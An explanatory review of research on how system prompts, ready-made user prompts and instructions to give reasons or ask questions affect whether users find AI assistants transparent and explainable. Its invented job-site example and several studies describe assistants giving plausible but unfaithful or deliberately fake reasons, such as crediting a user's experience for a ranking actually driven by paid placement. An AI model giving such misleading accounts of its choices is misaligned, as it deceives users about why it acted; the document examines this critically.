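# How prompt instructions affect whether users find AI assistants transparent and explainable

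## What an instruction changes and what users perceive

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive. Much of an assistant's behaviour comes from that training, but some comes from instructions in ordinary words, which a company, an app developer or the user adds to the conversation and can quickly change. Examples are "Give your reason for each suggestion" and "Ask me a question before you answer". People who write these instructions often hope that users will find the assistant more transparent and explainable, meaning roughly that users will feel they know what it is doing and why it gave its answer. Finding out whether an instruction has this effect requires evidence from users, because a reply can be full of reasons and still not give them that feeling. Different evidence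 is needed to tell whether the users' impression is correct.

### How instructions reach the model

Users see a conversation as an exchange of messages, but the model receives it as one long text containing all the messages so far, each labeled with its source. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model produces its reply one token at a time. The *system prompt*, near the start of the text, contains the instructions that a developer or company gives the model before the conversation, and it applies throughout. A *user prompt* is what the user types, including any instruction about how the model should answer, and it mostly concerns the current request. If the two conflict, the model should follow the system prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content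 and a user who asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, a request the model should refuse.

Some companies divide instructions into more ranks. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, "system" messages come only from OpenAI and "developer" messages come from whoever builds the app. OpenAI's messages outrank the developer's, which outrank the user's. People commonly call both of the upper layers the system prompt. This ranking affects explanations. If a user types "explain your choice" into an app whose developer has written "never discuss how you choose", the developer's instruction has priority. But the assistant should sometimes tell the user about a limit it is following. If a developer requires metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the assistant should answer in kilometres and mention that it cannot use miles, since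 changing the units without saying so would mislead the user. Users can leave standing instructions too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists custom instructions and memory among the parts of the product, beyond the model itself, that affect what people get.

Users typically see only their own messages, the replies and sometimes the assistant's exchanges with tools such as a web browser, and OpenAI notes that they may not know any other messages exist. According to Neumann and colleagues, most providers keep their system prompts confidential and instruct their models never to reveal them. This secrecy has some legitimate uses, such as protecting proprietary methods and making safety rules harder to circumvent.

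Anthropic, the company behind Claude, is more open than most, but it publishes only part of the instructions Claude receives. Its *System prompts* page gives the core prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps, but these do not apply to products that other developers build on the model. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt no longer mentions, and the reply described rules from feature-specific blocks that Anthropic had left out. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared five published Claude prompts with leaked versions and found an average of 3,080 words in the published texts and 20,215 in the leaked ones. Most of the extra text concerned the use of tools. This suggests that much may be missing from the official page, although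 leaks are hard to verify and the ratio is therefore rough.

The published prompt for Fable 5.1 includes an instruction to answer requests for an explanation with a high-level summary unless the user specifically asks for depth. A user who receives a short explanation from that assistant cannot tell from the conversation alone that an instruction made it short.

### One request under four instructions

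The following example, including its four replies, is invented. A job site has an assistant whose system prompt tells the model to recommend vacancies from the site's own list and to put employers who pay for placement first. A user writes that she has worked on a hotel front desk for six years, wants to stop working nights, and would like two jobs to look at. The site can leave its system prompt alone or add one line.

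| Line added to the system prompt | Reply to the same request (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | "You could look at patient coordinator at Larkfield Dental and office administrator at Tarn Street Legal." |
| "Give your reason for each suggestion" | "Patient coordinator at Larkfield Dental: you have six years' experience of looking after people at a desk, and the surgery closes at six. Office administrator at Tarn Street Legal: the job uses the booking and billing skills of front-desk work, and the hours are nine to five." |
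| "Ask me one question at a time and adjust" | "Before I suggest anything, would you like to go on dealing with the public, or would you prefer work away from the counter?" |
| "Say what you were told to do" | "My instructions are to recommend vacancies from this site's list and to put employers who pay for placement first. Larkfield Dental pays and Tarn Street Legal does not. The two jobs are patient coordinator at Larkfield Dental and office administrator at Tarn Street Legal." |

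Without an added instruction, the receptionist gets the names of two jobs and has to guess how they relate to her. When the prompt asks for reasons, the reply ties each job to something in her message. When it asks for questions, the first reply suggests no job. If she answers that she has had enough of the public, the next reply might drop reception work and suggest a post in an accounts department. She can see the suggestion change in response to her answer, though she isn't given a reason. The last reply contains a rule that she could not have guessed from the others, but she still has to work out for herself whether either job suits her.

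That last reply also depends on who asks for it. Here the site added the line and so gave permission. If the receptionist had typed the same words, an assistant that follows OpenAI's document could tell her its identity, its capabilities and which tools it has, but by default it would keep the text of the system and developer messages private. It should also avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August 2026 revision of the document added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Being clear about these is different from revealing the wording of a prompt, and a user who asks for the wording may be refused.

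### Two routes from an instruction to an impression

In the example, the added line is in the system prompt, which the receptionist never sees, so it can affect her impression only by changing the reply. An instruction that she reads can also affect her impression by telling her what to expect.

The clearest case is *prompt guidance*, a ready-made prompt that the interface offers the user to send. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating User Experience of ChatGPT-based Conversational Recommender Systems*, built an assistant for book and job recommendations that could show such a prompt under its welcome message, with a button that copied the text into the input box. The prompt asked ChatGPT to act as a personalised recommender, to "ask me questions one by one and wait for my answers", to adjust its recommendations to those answers and to help the user compare options. Users who read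 the prompt before sending it have a short description of how the conversation will go, so the assistant's questions look like steps in a procedure they started, when otherwise the same questions might look like stalling.

Users' expectations can affect their ratings even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the job site displays a notice that its assistant gives a reason for every suggestion, but sends the model no such instruction. Some users may credit the assistant with reasons that a stricter reader would not find. Others may notice that the reasons are missing and rate the assistant lower than they would have without the notice. The hidden line in the system prompt changes the reply without telling users what to expect. Prompt guidance changes both the reply and users' expectations, so a better rating afterwards does not show which change caused it.

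It matters to prompt writers whether users rated the assistant as more transparent because they had read the prompt or because the replies were better. If reading the prompt was the reason, moving the same words into the system prompt, where users don't see them, could lose the gain. If the replies were the reason, the move would keep the gain and give users less to read. An instruction to disclose is a mixed case, because users don't see the instruction itself but the reply tells them about the other instructions around it.

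### What users report and what is true

*Perceived explainability* is the degree to which users say the assistant gave reasons for its output. *Perceived transparency* is the degree to which users say they understand what the assistant does and how it produces its output or how that output fits their request. The receptionist who answered questions and saw the suggestions shift could reasonably rate the assistant high on transparency and low on explainability.

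Perceived transparency is the looser of the two terms, and researchers have used it to mean different things. Hellmann, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, in *Development of an Instrument for Measuring Users’ Perception of Transparency*, divide it into several dimensions, including input (what data the system uses) and functionality. In *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021), it means that the user understands why the system recommended the items. Zhang and colleagues asked whether users understood how well the recommendations matched their preferences, and a user could say yes without knowing how the system chose the recommendations. Two studies that both report a gain in "transparency" may therefore have found gains in different things.

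*Actual transparency* means that the assistant and the company that runs it give users access to true information about the assistant's instructions, data and workings. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards agency, lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy systems. Both describe the system, whatever its users believe. If a company publishes its full system prompt on a page that no user opens, perceived transparency does not change.

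Understanding needs the same care, because people can think they understand a system when they don't. The survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) separates self-reported understanding from objective measures, such as quizzes and tasks in which people predict the system's output. By an objective measure, the receptionist understands the job assistant if she can predict what it would have recommended to someone with a different history.

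Trust is the belief that the assistant is honest and reliable, usually with some willingness to act on its advice. Satisfaction is being pleased with what the assistant provided. Neither has to rise with perceived transparency. After reading that Larkfield Dental pays for its position, the receptionist may feel very well informed about the assistant and, reasonably, trust it less. If both jobs in the bare reply suit her, she may be satisfied with an assistant that explained nothing. Many studies of prompted assistants measure trust, empathy or reliance but not perceived transparency, so applying their results to perceived transparency requires further argument.

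A user can also give a high rating while holding a false belief about how the assistant chose. In the reply that gives reasons, the receptionist reads that Larkfield Dental suits her because of her six years at a desk. She finds this sensible and strongly agrees that the assistant explained its choice. Suppose the site's engineers then run her request again, replacing her six years at the hotel with six years in a warehouse. Larkfield Dental still comes first, but the reason given is now that warehouse work teaches people to keep careful records. Larkfield came first because of the payment, not her experience. She learned from the reply when the dental surgery closes, but nothing true about how the assistant chose.

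### Words for explanations

She read a *self-explanation*, the reasons a model states for its own answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, describe several forms, including step-by-step reasoning, lists of the input words that counted most, and statements of what would have changed the answer. For the job site, the last of these might read "if you had been willing to work nights, I would have suggested hotel management".

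A *post-hoc explanation* is written after the answer is fixed, by the same model or another. In the job reply, each reason follows the name of the job. Because the model produces its text in order, the sentence about desk experience cannot have helped to pick that job. The instruction to give reasons may still have altered the pick. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking a model to explain its decision can influence the decision, so the site's recommendations may change when it asks for reasons.

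A *reasoning trace* is the text a model generates before giving its answer. Unlike a justification written afterward, it may affect the answer. Companies do not always show it. OpenAI withholds the traces of some of its models from users and developers, partly because they may contain material that breaks its rules and partly for competitive reasons. At most, it shows a shortened version called a *reasoning summary*.

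*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the answer. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. The explanation in the warehouse test was plausible but not faithful, which researchers have also found in real models. The opposite also occurs. If an assistant recommended Larkfield because it had misread the closing time, and gave that closing time as its reason, the explanation would be faithful but wrong. Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical language may convince a lay person when a doctor would spot the flaw, and a recruiter might likewise reject a reason that satisfies the receptionist. Users' ratings of an explanation are evidence of its plausibility but cannot establish its faithfulness, because users don't see the process that produced the recommendation.

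*Appropriate reliance* means accepting the assistant's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It concerns what people do, regardless of what they say about the assistant. Eigner and Händler (2024), in *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, use "over-reliance" to mean failing to correct an AI's wrong recommendations. If the Larkfield job turns out to include a weekly night on call, the receptionist relies appropriately by turning it down, however good the assistant's reason sounded. Rejecting the Tarn Street job only because a chatbot suggested it, when it meets all her wishes, would be under-reliance.

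## Asking the model to justify its answers

An instruction such as "Give your reason for each suggestion" doesn't specify what the reason should contain or where it should go. The reason can come before or after the suggestion, and it can mention the receptionist's six years at a hotel desk or only the job itself. A prompt writer might also ask for an analogy with another field, or the assistant might give no reason and just say it has thought hard about her case. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) showed the same readers versions of all these. The study is early, used replies from GPT-3.5, which current assistants have long surpassed, and measured trust rather than perceived transparency. It is still useful because it covers an unusually wide range of justifications and because the result depended on how the researchers asked the question.

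### Reasons for a headline

GPT-3.5 had to write a headline for a short extract from a news article. In one version of the prompt, it had to give only the headline. In another, it had to explain how it chose the headline before giving it, and in a third, it had to give the headline first and then explain. In the cross-domain version, it had to imagine five headlines that the same journalist might write about another subject, such as science or pop culture, and use what it learned from them. In a deliberately dishonest version, it had to give a headline and then a "completely fake explanation" of the choice.

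The researchers also ran the versions with reasons a second time, adding five of the journalist's earlier articles and headlines to the prompt so that the explanation could refer to them. The fake version got unrelated articles. Including the journalist's work is the closest the study comes to using a person's own data, though the data didn't belong to the people judging the replies. The version that only claimed to have thought hard needed no instruction, because the researchers put "After thinking deeply and considering a wide range of possibilities" in front of a plain headline themselves.

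Ninety-nine people completed the survey, imagining they were reporters with assistants to help with headlines. For each of two extracts, they read eleven responses, one at a time. The paper's main text and appendix disagree on whether the eleventh was a second plain headline or the journalist's original. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether each response made sense, whether it helped them decide and whether they trusted the assistant. They then ranked some of the responses by trustworthiness, in three sets.

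The ratings showed no reliable difference between the styles on any of the three questions. For trust, the p-value was .60, meaning that if style had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 60% of the time. The average rating was close to 4 out of 5, even for the fake explanations. The rankings gave quite different results.

| Responses that participants ranked together | Order, most trusted first |
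|---|---|
| No earlier articles: reasons after, reasons before, fake reasons, bare claim | Reasons after and reasons before (no reliable difference), fake reasons, bare claim |
| Earlier articles: reasons after, reasons before, fake reasons | Reasons after, reasons before, fake reasons |
| Reasons before and cross-domain reasoning, each with and without earlier articles | Both versions with earlier articles, then both without (no reliable difference within either pair) |

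Giving reasons after the answer did best in the two sets that included it, but it clearly beat giving reasons before the answer only when the model could refer to the earlier articles. Reasoning by way of another field did no better than giving ordinary reasons.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that adding an explanation increases trust when people can compare responses. This slightly overstates what the rankings show, because no set included a headline with neither an explanation nor a boast. The response "without an explanation" included a boast about thinking long and deeply, which some participants said made them trust it less. The explained headlines may therefore have ranked higher partly because the boast irritated people. In the comments, some participants gave the lack of an explanation as a reason for distrust, while others gave it as a reason for trust.

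Each instruction also produced its own headline, so people may sometimes have preferred the headline rather than the justification. The researchers scored the headlines by how many words they shared with the journalist's original. These scores roughly followed the trust rankings, although most differences were too small to be reliable.

The fake explanations ranked low, but participants could not see how GPT-3.5 arrived at a headline, so they can only have judged how plausible each explanation sounded. The researchers acknowledge that the supposedly honest explanations may also have been unfaithful.

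### Why rating and ranking disagree

The same people gave both sets of answers about the same responses, in one sitting. Psychologists know this pattern from other fields. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) review many studies in which preferences change between *joint evaluation*, where people see the options together, and *separate evaluation*, where they see one at a time. They explain this with the *evaluability hypothesis*, which holds that some qualities are hard to judge without something to compare them with. In Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware thought better of a set with 24 intact pieces than of a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, although the larger set included the same 24. Few people know whether 24 pieces is a lot, but anyone can tell that a broken plate is bad. When people saw both sets together, they preferred the larger one.

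A justification is probably hard to judge on its own. A reader who sees one headline with one sensible reason has no standard for how full or specific the reason should be, and gives it a 4. The difference is obvious when the reader also sees a response that contains only boasts about deep thought.

Something similar happens when people score language models' answers. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers both singly and in pairs, and the two methods gave inconsistent results in 58% of 500 comparisons. Both methods used scores, so the ranking format alone does not explain the disagreement.

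The ranking format does contribute, though. Someone who ranks four responses has to put one of them last, even if all four seem fine, and the resulting order does not show how far apart they are. If most participants lean slightly the same way, the result can be highly statistically significant even when the difference is too small to matter. Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) avoided comparisons in *From latent factors to language* because asking people to compare explanations suggests to them that some must be better.

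Ordinary use is much closer to separate evaluation. The receptionist gets one reply from the job site and never sees what the assistant would have written under another system prompt. Sharma and colleagues also regard their ratings as the better guide to real use. But those ratings were not fully separate, since everyone read eleven responses to the same extract in a row and could remember the earlier ones. Some users also compare replies, for example by asking two assistants the same question. Sunstein (2018) points out in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that the reversals alone do not show whether either way of judging is reliable. A ranking can show a prompt writer that people can tell two wordings apart, but not that someone who meets only one of them will find the assistant any more transparent.

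### Explaining another system's decisions

People do report understanding more with a written explanation when the alternative is a chart they find hard to read. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) studied the charts engineers use to show which factors drove an AI system's prediction. Their seven examples included a plot of what matters for credit risk and a heatmap marking a suspected fault on a circuit board. In August 2026 they recruited 128 people online. Each person went through all seven charts twice, once with a written explanation beside each chart and once without, in random order.

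GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the explanations from the picture and some facts about the system. Its system prompt required six parts: the AI's purpose, the type of chart, how to read it, what it shows in this case, an example or analogy, and what follows in practice. After each chart, participants rated two statements on a five-point scale, one about understanding how the model works, which is close to perceived transparency, and one about trusting its prediction.

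With the explanation, average understanding rose by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust rose by 0.26, from 3.76 to 4.01 (the averages are rounded). Understanding rose for all seven charts, by 0.19 for the easiest and by 0.53 for the circuit board. People who rarely used such charts gained the most. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention and honesty check, but the gains among those 75 were slightly larger. In an earlier run with 63 other people and explanations from GPT-4o, understanding rose by 0.43 and trust by 0.30.

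The researchers then used a *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the gain in trust went together with the gain in understanding. The explanations raised understanding by 0.351 points, and each extra point of understanding went with 0.682 extra points of trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.239 points, nearly all of the 0.255-point total gain in trust in this analysis. The remaining 0.016 was indistinguishable from zero.

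The study does not establish that the text increased trust by improving understanding, because it did not vary understanding independently. Participants rated both, and someone who liked a fluent explanation may have given both higher ratings. Truss and colleagues raise the possibility of an "illusion" of understanding, and they gave no quiz that could rule it out. The prompt also included an instruction to mention improvements in accuracy where the sources reported them. Participants who read the text beside the circuit board learned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Reporting such an improvement can increase trust even if it doesn't explain anything.

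This result does not directly apply to an assistant that justifies its own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol was interpreting a chart of another system's behaviour, and anyone with the chart could check its reading. The job assistant has no such chart of itself, so the receptionist would have to trust its explanation of why it picked Larkfield Dental. Participants also did not compare prompts. The researchers tried simpler prompts while preparing the study and kept the one whose output most resembled explanations by experts. The 0.35 is therefore the effect of having a text at all, and nobody knows how much the six parts contributed.

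### Four prompts and a model as judge

*How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Oshchepkov and Tommasel, 2026) compared prompts that had language models explain music and film recommendations from three conventional programs. One program suggests what similar users liked, another uses mathematical patterns in past behaviour that have no plain meaning, and the third recommends the most popular items to everyone.

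The minimal prompt contained the recommended item and one sentence about how the program works. The context-rich prompt added the user's profile, favourite artists or genres and recent choices. Two other prompts used the same information as the context-rich one. One told the model to analyse the user's preferences before explaining, and the other, the persona prompt, told it to write like a critic with a personalised newsletter. For comparison, the researchers also filled in sentence templates, such as one saying that the user often listens to this artist.

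GPT-4.1-mini, not people, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, transparency, satisfaction and accuracy. It had also written some of the explanations. The prompt with prior analysis got the highest average for transparency, 3.88 for music and 3.71 for films. The persona prompt scored highest for persuasiveness but slightly lower for transparency than the context-rich prompt, by 0.07 for music and 0.12 for films. GPT-4.1-mini saw only the final explanations and not the analysis before them, so the scores don't measure the effect of letting users read a model's reasoning.

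The analysis prompt scored only slightly higher than the context-rich prompt. Averaging the published scores for the three programs gives a lead of about 0.16 points for music and about 0.02 for films. The planned statistical tests did not compare the two prompts.

For music, the popularity program's fixed sentences, which could truthfully say little more than that a song was popular, scored 1.01 for transparency, almost the lowest possible score. The analysis prompt produced explanations that tied the same songs to the listener's tastes, and these scored 3.71, even though the program had not used those tastes to choose the songs. The judge received the user's profile, the item and the explanation, but no record of how the program worked, so it could not distinguish a true account from an invented one. Its transparency scores therefore measured something closer to plausibility. Oshchepkov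 and Tommasel warn that such explanations may convince users that the program chose items for reasons it did not use.

Scores like these can show that prompts change the text in consistent ways. For instance, the context-aware prompts scored higher than the minimal one with all three models that wrote the explanations. A prompt writer could reasonably use such scores to discard weak drafts, but they do not show that a person would notice the difference or feel better informed. The judge's preference for model-written explanations over fixed sentences has some human support. According to the review *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024), 97 participants in an earlier study by Lubos and colleagues also preferred the model-written ones, though this does not show that they understood the recommendations better.

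### When people rate the explanations

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) checks such judges directly. A language model explained film recommendations under 18 prompts, and 14 models, including that one, scored the explanations. Then 216 people rated explanations from five of the prompts. Each person saw eight explanations, all from the same prompt, so nobody could compare prompts.

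Some prompts included an instruction that the explanation should make the recommender system more transparent to the user. People rated the resulting explanations higher for transparency, a medium-sized effect, but not reliably higher for helping them understand why they were shown the film. The model judges gave higher ratings on both questions. GPT-4.1-mini was not one of the 14 judges, but this mismatch is a good reason not to treat its transparency scores as predictions of human ratings.

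The sentence about transparency is one of the simplest instructions a prompt writer could add, and this is one of the few studies to test such an instruction on people and measure perceived transparency. The cleanest comparison is between two of the five prompts that differed only in that sentence. Its overall effect there was small, with average ratings across all six questions of 3.57 with the sentence and 3.50 without it.

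The best-rated prompt, at 3.63, told the model to aim for transparency and to write for someone who knows nothing about recommender systems. It gave no information about the viewer's tastes or how the system had chosen the film, so the model made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. The worst-rated prompt, at 3.12, supplied only the actual path by which the system had reached the film, such as a genre it shared with one the viewer had watched. Length may explain part of this gap, since the worst-rated prompt typically produced a single sentence and people tended to rate longer explanations higher. The raters were also judging recommendations meant for someone else, which makes an invented preference harder to spot.

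An explanation can also be true about the user but wrong about how the system made its choice. Manderlier and colleagues tested this with 326 students and staff at a Belgian university, who each received three film recommendations. The recommendation program describes each viewer as a mixture of five general types and predicts ratings from that mixture. One group got explanations that a language model wrote based on these types, a second got explanations that mentioned films they had liked, a third got a combination, and the rest got none. The program does not consult a list of liked films when it recommends, so the second kind of explanation was unfaithful.

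People nevertheless rated it as more transparent than the first kind, both for explaining why they got the film and for showing in broad terms how the system works. The differences were small, and some may come from the prompt for the faithful version, which forbade any mention of the method or of how the viewer's types were weighted. Participants complained that the resulting sentences could have applied to any film or any user. An explanation that openly described the types might have done better. Combining both kinds of reason did not help, and it left people less satisfied than either kind alone.

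*Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025) also found, among 759 people, that explanations drawing on the viewer's history met viewers' needs better than generic ones and made viewers more inclined to watch the film. The paper reported effects on needs and intentions, not transparency. In interviews, some people found very detailed explanations redundant.

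Users may also skip the reasons. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) measured people's trust in search-based answers before and after adding an explanation, and some participants ignored the explanation when they felt they already knew the topic. Finding out whether reasons help people notice wrong answers requires a different kind of test. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), for example, controlled how often the AI was right.

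In the studies of charts and recommendations, the model was explaining a separate program. Sharma and colleagues had a model justify its own answers, as most assistants do when a prompt asks for reasons, but they asked participants about trust rather than transparency. The evidence that such an instruction raises perceived transparency is therefore indirect. The most promising kind of justification mentions something the user recognises, which on the job site would be the receptionist's six years at the front desk. But that justification would have misled the receptionist, since Larkfield Dental was listed first because it had paid.

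## Telling the model how to conduct the conversation

A prompt can also give the model a role ("act as a careers adviser") or a procedure ("ask me one question at a time") without mentioning reasons. If users then find the model more transparent, it must be because of how the conversation went or what they read about it beforehand.

The main evidence of a gain is Zhang and colleagues' experiment with their ChatGPT-based recommender. There have been few similar studies. *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 23 studies published up to early 2025, found only two that used large language models.

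### Finding five books and five jobs

The researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to use the assistant with or without prompt guidance. The guided version offered the 68-word prompt that told ChatGPT to ask one question at a time and help compare options. The prompt ended with "You can ask me the first question now." The other participants had to write their own opening request, such as one for books on European history.

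Each participant chose five books and five jobs that suited them, doing the two tasks in random order. After each task, they rated 18 statements about the assistant and its recommendations from 1 to 5. The guided group gave reliably higher ratings on four of the statements, according to the paper. The last column below is calculated from the published F values, which compare the difference between the groups with the variation within them.

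| Quality rated | With the prompt | Without it | F(1,98) | p-value implied by F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 4.05 | 3.52 | 6.316 | .014 |
| Transparency | 4.29 | 3.94 | 6.55 | .012 |
| Ease of use | 4.27 | 3.92 | 4.086 | .046 |
| Adaptability (feeling "in sync" with the chatbot) | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.009 | .92 |

The gains in explainability, transparency and ease of use were larger for people with less experience of recommender systems, such as the ones on Amazon and LinkedIn. The researchers also looked at experience with ChatGPT, confidence with technology and readiness to trust, but reported no such pattern for them.

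Some effects depended on the task. When people looked for jobs, the prompt increased the perceived accuracy of the recommendations and people's sense of control. When they looked for books, it reduced both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that choosing a job involves many factors, which makes a series of questions worthwhile. They also mention that some participants noticed recommendations for books that don't exist. Another possible reason is that a reader who wants a suspense novel can say so in one sentence, so the questions only delay the recommendations.

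### What the two statements asked

The statement for explainability was "The chatbot explained why the items were recommended to me." This measures perceived explainability directly, and a gain of half a point is surprising for a prompt that never asks for an explanation. The request to compare options may explain the gain, because it is hard to compare two jobs without mentioning the advantages of each. The model can also refer to what the user has just said they like when it makes a suggestion. But the researchers did not count how many replies contained reasons. ChatGPT may have explained more, or users may have given higher ratings because they felt that recommendations based on their own answers needed no further explanation.

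The statement for transparency was "I understood how well the recommendations matched my preferences." This covers only one part of perceived transparency, whether users can see how the output fits their request. Users who have just answered several questions about their working lives have their preferences fresh in mind and can easily compare a job with them. The statement doesn't cover whether users understood how ChatGPT chose the job, so the result isn't evidence that a series of questions will make this clear to them.

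### Eighteen outcomes and one threshold

If the prompt had no effect on anything, testing 18 outcomes at the 5% threshold would still produce about one significant difference on average (18 × .05 = 0.9). Zhang and colleagues report only that the p-values for explainability and transparency were below .05, but the exact values follow from the F values. With 1 and 98 degrees of freedom, the square root of F is a t-value with 98 degrees of freedom. This t-value is 2.51 for explainability (√6.316), which gives a p-value of about .014, and 2.56 for transparency (√6.55), which gives about .012.

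The *Bonferroni correction* guards against flukes by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives .05/18, or about .0028. Both p-values are more than four times that, and F would have had to reach about 9.4 to pass. The prompt's opposite effects on perceived accuracy in the two tasks come closer (F = 8.725, p ≈ .004) but also miss the threshold.

Bonferroni is a strict test, especially when the same people give all the ratings and the outcomes tend to move together. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure aims to limit the proportion of flukes among the findings that pass. It compares the smallest p-value with .0028, the second smallest with .0056, the third with .0083, and so on. The results for explainability and transparency fail this test too.

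Two arguments favour the study, but each has a weakness. The first is that a researcher who had picked only explainability and transparency in advance would need p-values below .025, and both would pass. But the paper's research question covers user experience in general and doesn't single out any outcome. The second is that the paper reports four significant differences, all in the prompt's favour, when chance would produce about one. This would be more persuasive if the outcomes were independent, because a guided group that happened to include more generous raters could have produced several of these differences at once.

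The figures for adaptability contain an error. The paper reports an F of 0.009 with a p-value below .001, but an F that small would give a p-value of about .92. The F is probably a misprint, because the effect size reported with it (.048) is close to those for explainability (.050) and transparency (.042). An F that matched this effect size would give a p-value closer to .01, so the reported p-value is doubtful too.

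The result is promising but needs to be replicated. The differences in explainability and transparency are a little under half a standard deviation, so a second study would need more than 100 people to have a good chance of detecting them.

### Reading the prompt or answering the questions

Even if the gain is real, the experiment can't show whether it came from reading the prompt or from the conversation that followed. The groups also differed in another way, because participants without the prompt had to write their own request. A third group with the same words hidden in the system prompt would have separated the effect of reading them from the effect of the conversation.

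The paper doesn't report how many guided users sent the ready-made prompt, but the word counts from its logs give some indication. Guided users entered an average of 113 words per conversation, and the others entered 46. (These counts are too low to include ChatGPT's replies.) The difference is 68 words, exactly the length of the offered prompt, so perhaps nearly all guided users sent it and otherwise wrote about as much as the other group. But the paper reports no significant effect of the prompt on word counts, which would be strange if almost all of them had pasted it in.

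*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, tests the effect of an assistant's questions separately from that of the visible prompt. The 180 participants used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or a flat in Chicago. Everyone pressed a button to send the same fixed request, which contained no instructions about how the assistant should behave. The assistant answered half of them at once and asked the other half two questions first, such as whether they would install the lock themselves or have someone do it. The researchers had prepared all the questions and answers in advance with the help of language models, so the replies were equally long and similar in structure.

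People who had answered questions agreed more strongly that "The assistant understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (an average of 5.4 out of 7 versus 4.9, p = .020). They were also more satisfied (5.3 versus 4.9). The groups did not differ reliably in trust or in how clearly they felt they could tell the assistant what mattered to them.

So an assistant's questions can change users' impressions even when users have no instructions to read. This makes it more plausible that the conversation itself contributed to the gain in Zhang's study. The evidence is indirect, because Zheng and colleagues asked whether users felt understood, while perceived transparency concerns how well they understand the assistant. The recommendations also differed between the groups. They followed the person's stated preference if the assistant had asked a question, but were otherwise chosen at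 random from the two options. People may have felt understood because they were asked or because the recommendation suited them better.

The group that had answered questions came away with a better impression, but also checked the answers less. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when it had to be installed within one. The group that had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct answers (76% against 61%) and spent less time reading each answer (an average of 55 seconds against 81).

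People accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Once the assistant had asked about installation and followed the reply, people may have thought the matter was settled, although the preference and the deadline were separate things. If the receptionist says she has had enough of dealing with the public and the assistant then suggests an accounts department, she may be less likely to notice that the job includes a night shift.

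### Roles and tone in the system prompt

Recent experiments have tested hidden instructions about role or tone on people, but those described here measured trust, satisfaction or liking, so readers can only guess how the instructions affect transparency.

In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 three system prompts. One made it energetic and sociable, one made it structured and careful, and one was neutral. The 26 participants, mostly young men who studied or worked in computing, saw the assistants named as Titan, Europa and Neptune and did not know how they differed. Each person used each assistant for a different task: planning a holiday in Turkey, choosing a smartphone or judging a claim about a detox diet.

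Trust depended on the combination of assistant and task (p = .037). For the holiday, people trusted the sociable assistant most (5.62, against 4.50 for the neutral one). For the phone, they trusted the neutral assistant most (5.94, against 4.72 for the sociable one), and for the detox claim, they trusted the careful one most (5.53, against 4.58 for the neutral one). Each person used each assistant only once, so each average comes from eight or nine people, and a repeat of the study could easily produce a different order.

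The participants' comments suggest a reason for the pattern that also fits Zhang's results. Follow-up questions helped people who were still working out what kind of holiday they wanted. People choosing a phone had a budget and a list of priorities, and some found repeated questions annoying. For the detox claim, participants wanted research, links and other ways to check what the assistant told them. This is closer to a wish for transparency than anything in the ratings. The replies differed in length as well as tone, averaging 146 words for the sociable assistant and 90 for the careful one.

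Preferences also vary between people. In *Understanding User Preferences for Interaction Styles in Conversational Recommender System*, Mahmud, Berkovsky and colleagues (2025) showed people two scripted clothes-shopping dialogues, one brief and direct and the other more exploratory, with context and alternatives. Among the 139 people who clearly preferred one, the choice depended partly on age, gender and how much control they liked to have. The researchers predicted which dialogue people preferred, but did not test whether either made the assistant easier to understand.

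*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) compared a friendly and a direct system prompt for a chatbot that guided people across a map to an embassy. Users of the friendly version were more satisfied with the communication, and more of them found the embassy. The friendly version also repeated directions when users seemed confused, so its advantage may come from extra help as well as warmth. A third group, which had no chatbot and clicked through written directions, did best.

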